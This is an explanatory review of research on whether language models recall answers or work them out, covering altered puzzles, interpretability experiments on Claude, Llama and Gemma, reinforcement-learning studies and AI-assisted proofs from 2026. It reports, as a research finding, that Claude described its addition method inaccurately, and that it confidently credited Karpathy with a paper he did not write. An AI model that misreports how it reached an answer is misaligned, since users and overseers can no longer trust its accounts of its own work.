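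In the altered version, the contestant wants a particular sheep that belongs to a billionaire. The other two doors hide an ordinary sheep and a car. The host can't tell the sheep apart, and opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three equally likely cases:

- If the contestant first picked the billionaire's sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one.
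- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host had to reveal the billionaire's, which didn't happen.
- If the contestant picked the car, the host had a one in two chance of revealing the ordinary sheep.

The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep with a probability of 1/3 + 0 + 1/6, or 1/2. In two thirds of those cases, the contestant has already picked the billionaire's sheep, so the contestant should stay. Several models nevertheless recommended switching, as in the original problem. A model relying on recall would be expected to make this mistake, but the evidence comes from a single puzzle that is also harder than the original. People who know the Monty Hall problem might well make the same mistake.

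### Does more time to reason help?

Extended reasoning made models more accurate on the wider set of 20 counterintuitive probability problems from which Avena and colleagues drew the puzzles. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%, compared with an average of 59% across all models and settings. The models that lost the most accuracy on the disguised puzzles were mainly those without extended reasoning. In the planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more working when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The longer working may have partly compensated for the loss of meaningful names, which normally help it.

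Reasoning may also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues explicitly turned reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and used default settings for the other models. Corrêa and colleagues recorded reasoning from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default settings, so it may have reasoned about the riddles too. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally reasons before answering, and it got only 47.0% of the altered riddles right.

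More reasoning seems to help less with hidden requirements. In CORE-100, Li and colleagues left the models' reasoning at its default settings, and nine of the ten models were still less selective than the human raters. Telling four of the models to think step by step changed their selectivity by at most 0.013. The prompt for a planning problem states every rule, so a model can use extra reasoning to check each move against the rules. But the car-wash question leaves the crucial requirement unstated, and a model can write at length about distance and fuel without considering where the car is.

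## Does the model look answers up or work them out?

A right answer to an altered question is evidence that the model took the change into account, but it doesn't show how. The model may have recalled one part of the answer and worked out the rest. To find out, researchers alter intermediate results inside the model and see how the answer changes.

### How researchers trace an answer through a model

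In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces its answers. The model's layers contain neurons, units that each produce one number. A neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. They labelled each feature by reading passages that activated it. For example, they called a feature "Texas" if those passages were mostly about Texas.

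Next, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the model's answer. They kept only the connections that mattered most. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows possible steps from the prompt to the answer.

The graph describes the imitation, not Claude itself, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis. To test it, they turned groups of features up or down in Claude and checked whether the effects matched the graph. They settled the labels and groups before running these tests.

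The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases are good evidence that a mechanism exists in this model, but not of how often the model uses it.

### A question with a missing middle step

When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then recalled its capital.

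The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce Austin. The other skipped the "Texas" step. When the researchers turned down the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they turned down the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They recorded the "California" features from the same question about Oakland, then inserted them in place of the "Texas" features in the Dallas question. Claude answered Sacramento. If it had only recalled a stored sentence about Dallas, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked for other places, though for some that were not US states, the researchers had to insert the features at greater strength.

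A medical example had the same structure. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other textbook signs of preeclampsia, without naming the condition. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, another symptom. When the researchers suppressed the "preeclampsia" features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

Claude answered the Dallas question with two facts from training, but it had to use the first to find the second. The second lookup needs "Texas", which Claude had to supply itself. Using one result to choose the next lookup is a simple form of computation, though a defender of the recall claim could describe the whole process as just two lookups.

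### How models add

Addition is a better test because the answer doesn't have to be a stored fact. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in the model. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, only 95 satisfies both.

Claude looks up the last digit in a memorised addition table for single digits. But the same "6 and 9" feature was active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped the "6 and 9" feature for a "9 and 9" feature, Claude predicted 1998. Claude can therefore use the same memorised entry in many different calculations.

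Claude described its method incorrectly. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People usually explain addition this way, but the graph showed a different method.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of four other models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, had found a less orderly method. The researchers gave each model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity from a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. The model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and late layers.

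Of the most important neurons for each operation, 91% roughly followed a simple rule. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. When the correct answer was 158, many such neurons each raised its score slightly, and together they made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule applies to many problems, so the model has not memorised the individual sums, but the researchers found no single procedure that connects the rules.

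*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found more order in how models add than the earlier study did. It examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which the earlier study also covered, and Llama 3.1 8B. It used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for a model to memorise.

They found that the models represent a number approximately as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

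The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. C is a matrix that converts these nine values into one of the model's vectors. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Steps round the circle (T) | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it means |
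|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with one for the first number of another sum. Inserting the model's own vector for that number raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by up to 3.09. The helix for the answer also appeared at the last token, where the model has to produce the answer.

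The helix worked less well for other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, dividing into whole numbers and solving a simple equation, a general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of the vectors preserved more of what the model needed. Even in addition, the models made mistakes. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that is active for answers ending in 5 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but it could be one of many neurons reading the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activity of individual neurons in GPT-J with the same helices. The rough and exact paths in Claude also resemble the straight and circular parts of the helix. The model doesn't look up the whole sum in any of these accounts, which fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that the training documents with the most influence on reasoning answers seldom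 contained those answers.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude improvises a line of verse and looks for a rhyme only at the end, as one might expect of a model that writes one token at a time. They asked it for a rhyming couplet. After a first line about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

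Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They affected the words in the middle of the line as well as the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led to "habit".

The researchers also inserted words of their own. After a line ending in "gentle light", Claude had written about a "peaceful night". When the researchers turned up the feature for "green" at the line break, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

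Claude could still have chosen "rabbit" by recall, since rabbits and carrots often appear together and "grab it" is an obvious rhyme. But it also had to write a line that made sense and led to that word. Its success with "green" is hard to explain as recall of a familiar couplet, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the rest, or Claude may not always plan.

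This result complicates the claim that models retrieve the most familiar pattern. If the model has already chosen the last word of a line, the most familiar next word may not be the best one to write, because the line also has to lead to that ending.

### When the name is familiar but the answer isn't

The model's internal states also contain something close to a familiarity signal, which affects whether it answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. Responding as an assistant in a conversation, Claude said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. When they instead gave it the name in plain text to continue, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

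In a conversation, Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. When the researchers turned up these "known" features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, Claude named a sport, seemingly at random. Turning them down for Michael Jordan sometimes made Claude express uncertainty.

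The signal can be wrong because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. The familiar name had apparently switched off the refusal, and Claude then guessed a plausible paper from the right field.

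Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in three small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They called a film, song, city or basketball player known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One direction in the model's internal space was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown ones. The first was active for *12 Angry Men*, and the second for "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

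They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing the model's internal state in the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Removing that direction greatly reduced refusals, but pushing the state in the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models. They had found both directions in models without post-training, so post-training seems to have reused a signal that was already there.

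The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention through which the model normally gathers facts about a name. The direction can therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact, in addition to determining whether it reports one.

Neither study counted how often the names appeared in the training text. Ferrando and colleagues measured what the models could recall, which probably depends on frequency but isn't the same thing. Their pushes were also very strong, about twice the size of the internal state in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong pushes, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

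### Is there a switch between recall and reasoning?

If a model sometimes recalls and sometimes reasons, its internal state might reveal which it is about to do. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in models from four families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that mainly need memory, such as the capital of the United States. They then subtracted the average internal states:

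r = (average h for reasoning questions) − (average h for memory questions)

Here h is the vector at the last token of the question. The resulting direction, r, separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. The separation was gradual, and programming tasks, which need both skills, fell near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along r correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed.

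As the models answered questions, the researchers also pushed them along r. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but raised Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Pushing the other way generally improved answers to memory questions.

Another experiment used GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and new versions of some of them with the numbers and other details changed. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals. A slight push improved accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the originals in training and were partly recalling the answers.

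Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, questions what the direction represents. In a test of 400 questions on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated math problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a program that looked only at which words the questions contained reached 96%. The direction could therefore represent a question's subject or vocabulary rather than how the model answers it.

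Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the original direction was only about 0.45 on average, an angle of about 63 degrees. A direction found before this training may therefore not detect recall afterwards.

Nabi did not alter the model's internal states, so the study cannot rule out that the direction affects reasoning. Hong and colleagues did alter internal states, and their results are better evidence that it does. But moving a model towards states typical of mathematics could improve its mathematics without switching it from recall to reasoning. The evidence supports a useful distinction between types of question, but it does not show that models switch between two ways of answering them.

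### Changing one number

A simpler way to detect a memorised answer is to change a number in the problem and see whether the model still gives the old result. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this test in 11 languages on three reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems that the models had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any working. These cases raise the most suspicion of memorisation, because the model could have recalled the answer rather than calculated it internally.

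After the change, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems in at least one of ten attempts. When it could write out its reasoning first, the figure fell to 20%. The pattern was similar in other languages, with figures around 30% without written reasoning. These percentages overstate memorisation somewhat, because about 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer.

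When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the largest model solved 81% of the English ones without written reasoning and 99% with it. This is evidence against recall that depends on the exact wording, but a model could still match a reworded problem to the original and retrieve its answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculate. The edited problems support a weaker conclusion, because the test only checked whether a model repeated the old answer. It could not distinguish a model that recalculated correctly from one that gave a new but wrong answer. Models repeated the old answer less often when they wrote out their reasoning, which does suggest that working through a problem can override a remembered answer.

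### Reasoning in order to remember

Written reasoning can improve a model's recall as well as replace it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions. All three models did better with reasoning switched on, even though most of the questions needed only one fact and left little to work out. There was no sign that reasoning helped more on the questions that needed several steps.

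Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

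Across many questions, supplying the facts this way improved results much more than supplying meaningless text. Recalling related facts apparently makes the missing one easier to retrieve. This resembles Kambhampati and colleagues' suggestion that a reasoning model extends its own prompt, except that here the content of the added text clearly matters.

But meaningless text also helped. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The extra tokens give the model more passes through its layers, and it seems to use them to improve its answer even when the text contains no information. The benefit had a limit, and on the first set results got worse beyond about 2,000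 tokens.

Using recalled facts as a guide is also risky, because the model may invent some of them. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but did not disappear.

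### Both processes in one answer

These experiments make it hard to classify a whole answer as either retrieved or worked out. Claude remembers which state Dallas is in and uses that to find the state's capital. It looks up 6 + 9 while estimating the size of a larger sum. Gemini lists kings it remembers to reach one it could not name immediately. In each case, the model recalls some of the content and computes which content it needs or how to combine it. The recall claim is partly right about many answers, but wrong as a general account of how models produce them.

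Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the arithmetic studies used models from 2021 to 2024. The studies of known names and of a reasoning direction used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only *Thinking to Recall* tested models as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it compared their outputs under different conditions without examining their internal states.

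Researchers disagree about whether such detailed explanations will become available for current models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work with more immediate uses in safety. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters.

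According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It may be better at calculating internally, or it may have memorised more solutions.

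## Can learned patterns add up to long reasoning and new results?

Most of the tests so far involved short answers or problems with known solutions. But current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and in 2026 they helped prove several famous open conjectures. A defender of the retrieval account can reply that each step is still a familiar pattern. That may be so, but the account would then be a claim about steps rather than answers.

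### How familiar steps reach an unfamiliar place

Suppose a model has memorised the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 and has to multiply 7,368 by 4. It writes that 4 × 8 is 32, so the last digit is 2 and 3 carries over. With that line now part of its input, it writes that 4 × 6 is 24, which makes 27 with the carried 3, and continues until it reaches 29,472. By combining memorised facts with the digit carried from each line to the next, the model can find a product that its training text doesn't contain.

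As with prompts, there are far more possible chains of reasoning than any training text could contain. A choice of 10 familiar moves at each step gives 10^20 possible chains of 20 steps. After a few steps, the model is continuing a text that nobody has written before, so "the most familiar continuation" can only mean a familiar kind of step.

Long chains of reasoning are also fragile. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this kind of calculation to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong.

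The calculation assumes that the model never corrects a step. Suppose it notices 90% of its wrong steps and redoes them, and never rejects a right one. The share of accepted steps that are right rises to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.001), or about 99.9%. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps 36% of the time. But real errors are not independent, and a model that has misunderstood the problem may approve the same mistake every time it checks.

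Models have to learn to check their work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that saw only error-free mathematics solutions in pretraining. It did not learn to correct errors, and a short period of post-training was too late to teach it to. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that models improved less under reinforcement learning if they did not already verify and backtrack. So checking is a learned pattern too, but it can change the reasoning a model would otherwise have followed.

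### Does written reasoning fail on unfamiliar problems?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known sceptical experiment, reported in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The puzzles used two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, which turns LOVE into YBIR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns LOVE into OVEL. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

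The models solved every puzzle that used a combination from training. When the researchers trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, they got 0.01% right, writing correct intermediate strings but wrong final answers. The researchers attribute this to the models carrying on as if the puzzle were the most similar one from training. Asked to shift the letters of LOVE by 13 places twice, such a model would correctly write YBIR but then rotate it to BIRY instead of shifting the letters back to LOVE.

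Another test reversed the order of the operations. Shifting and then rotating gives the same answer as rotating and then shifting, so a model trained on only one order could still reach BIRY. The models always gave the right answer but wrote the intermediate string for the order used in training. This is good evidence of pattern-following, because the written steps did not match the instructions.

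The models also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than the four-letter strings in training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning works on problems close to the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond it. They found similar behaviour in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles.

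These puzzles are much narrower than reasoning in general. A model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that other lengths exist, whereas the training data of a model trained on the web includes the same operations applied to many kinds of input. The models could handle the missing combination after a further round of training in which it made up just 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the models depend on similar examples, but it also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

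They also prove an upper limit on a model's error that rises with the difference between training and test data. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not predict that a model will fail on unfamiliar problems. Some models clearly don't fail on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found valid plans for new problems even when every name in them was a random string.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

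Long reasoning became common with reinforcement learning, so it matters what that training adds. If it only makes a model repeat what it could already do, the limits of pretraining still apply. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

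chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model much more reliable, but it has also lost the ability to solve problem B.

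Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with more attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the working for school problems that the base model rarely got right, to rule out lucky guesses. At least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems.

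They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own more likely solutions, though they tested only two problems. They conclude that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning.

Even if that is right, it does not support the recall claim. A solution that a base model writes once in 128 attempts need not be in its training text. The model may have worked it out by a method it rarely uses or rarely completes without a mistake.

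There is a simple reason why this kind of training might add little. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the update for each attempt depends on

(reward − average reward) ÷ spread of the rewards

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if a model fails every attempt at a problem, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

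### When training builds something new

That explanation implies that training should extend a model's abilities when the problems are hard but not impossible for it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with 100-million-parameter models. In pretraining, the models saw artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct in the tests only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same lengths made the models more reliable, but they solved no more problems even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, also improved their results on problems with 15 to 20, which were longer than any in either stage of training.

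These models were within the size range that Zhao and colleagues used, and they did solve problems longer than those in their training data. To do so, they needed practice with slightly longer problems, which the letter-puzzle models did not get.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could see what their model had learned, because every step in their puzzles either followed the rules or didn't. The model had to reduce a string to one target letter using rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". Applying the rules one at a time turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The harder problems were too long to finish this way within the 256-token limit.

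Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved the hard problems within 16 attempts. It did so by combining rules into single steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on other problems. The pretraining examples contained only single-rule steps, so the model had built a new procedure entirely from familiar parts.

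The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits. The model is small and the task is narrow, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens in commercial models.

Other experiments suggest that knowing the parts is not always enough. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions, f and g, separately and then learned to calculate f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them the model did not improve at all, although it could solve each part on its own. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but almost none on problems that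 needed a new strategy.

According to Qu, the result depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training. Qu tested three small models that could carry out every part of a task. Some did not improve because they never found a full solution, but a modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving. Cai and colleagues similarly gave larger models 20 worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from the stronger model's solutions.

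The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills that pretraining covered well, but it can also build new combinations of those skills when a model occasionally succeeds by chance. Neither process requires the final answer to be in the training text.

### Could a model trained on old physics discover relativity?

A more ambitious sceptical claim, made by Misra (2025) in *Language models*, is that a model can only work within the conceptual structures it has learned. Misra imagines a model with unlimited computing power that has learned only physics from before 1915. He thinks it could refine Newton's physics and connect existing results creatively, but would never arrive at relativity. Relativity required physicists to reject absolute time, which he argues meant creating a new conceptual structure.

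A 1915 cutoff for the training data is too late for this example. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so the model would have read about both. A fair version would end the training data before 1905, or ask the model to produce the general theory of relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

"Never" is also too strong if computing power is unlimited. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so a model that kept sampling would eventually write any text, including Einstein's papers. Yue and colleagues make the same point about picking tokens at random. The important questions are whether a model could find the theory in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it or anyone else would recognise the right one.

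Misra's argument fits his Bayesian account of language models, since no evidence can raise the probability of an idea that starts at zero. But a model that can combine procedures gives some small probability to many combinations that nobody has tried. Einstein also combined existing work, including Hendrik Lorentz's equations and Bernhard Riemann's geometry. Misra's argument therefore depends on distinguishing between connecting old ideas and creating new ones, and he does not say how to do that.

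### Solutions that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers containing the solutions. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

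This was retrieval by literature search rather than recall from the model's parameters. It was useful because the person who keeps the list had missed the papers. It also shows how easily an old result can look new. Thousands of obscure problems have a scattered literature, so an answer that surprises an expert may have been in print for decades.

### Three proofs from 2026

That explanation is much less plausible for the most famous open problems, because mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a published solution.

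**Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, it uses forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed. The proof adds a smooth outside force to the equations.

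The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted this approach after hearing that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made progress with a similar method on the related Euler equations. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had not used their prompts, models or proof, and that its model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. He also said that the Navier–Stokes proof took shape over the preceding weekend. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI had already heard of the pair's progress by then. Live Science reports that Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, and that the company denies his prompts could have influenced its model.

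The dispute matters more for credit than for the recall claim. In either case, people came up with the general approach. If OpenAI's account is right, the model applied a published approach to a problem it had not yet solved. If Buckmaster's is right, someone may also have pointed the model towards the approach that would work, which is a large part of solving a hard problem. But Buckmaster and Alpöge did not yet have a proof for Navier–Stokes that the model could have copied. On 20 November they released one for the equations with no outside force, which they produced with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

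The **VP ≠ VNP** conjecture, from the late 1970s, compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of larger tables, and the conjecture states that there are none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on 23 November. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) additions and multiplications, and OpenAI's shows that it takes at least about exp(log^(5/4) n). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n.

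The Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) adds that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, which suggests that the models did more than apply a standard method.

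**The Riemann hypothesis**, a conjecture from 1859, states that certain zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Aaronson (2026) recalls in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an earlier AI proof had shown that they lie within 3/8 of that line. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a model working with an expert who chose much of the direction.

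### What the proofs rule out

A model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody had written, so the 2026 proofs refute the broad version of the recall claim, which holds that everything a model writes, however long, is retrieved stored content. They also count against the idea that a model's written reasoning is reliable only for problems very similar to those in the training text.

A defender of the retrieval view could still say that the steps were familiar and the search was enormous. Kambhampati has long argued that a language model can help solve hard problems if it proposes answers and a reliable program checks them, and Lean is such a program. On this view, Karpathy's "hazy recollection" could produce the proposals, because the checker would reject those with wrong details.

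The size of the search does not fully explain the result, though. If 10,000 agents all ran for 88 hours, together they did about 100 years of one agent's work. Even at 1,000 moves per second each, they would have tried only about 3 × 10^12 moves. There are 10^20 possible chains of just 20 steps with 10 choices at each step, and the proof of a famous conjecture is much longer than 20 steps. Blind search would have failed, so the models must have been good at choosing which moves to try in a new situation.

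Whether the steps were familiar depends on what counts as a step. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks that each line follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. At that level, every proof consists of familiar moves, including every human proof, so we learn nothing particular about language models by calling the steps familiar. The claim is informative only for larger units, such as a method or a construction.

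The evidence about those larger units is mixed. OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes had a known human origin. But the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read it that night. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages reproduced on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. She also complained that the proof kept citing earlier work without explaining why that work applied. These were her first impressions, but she would have recognised a standard construction.

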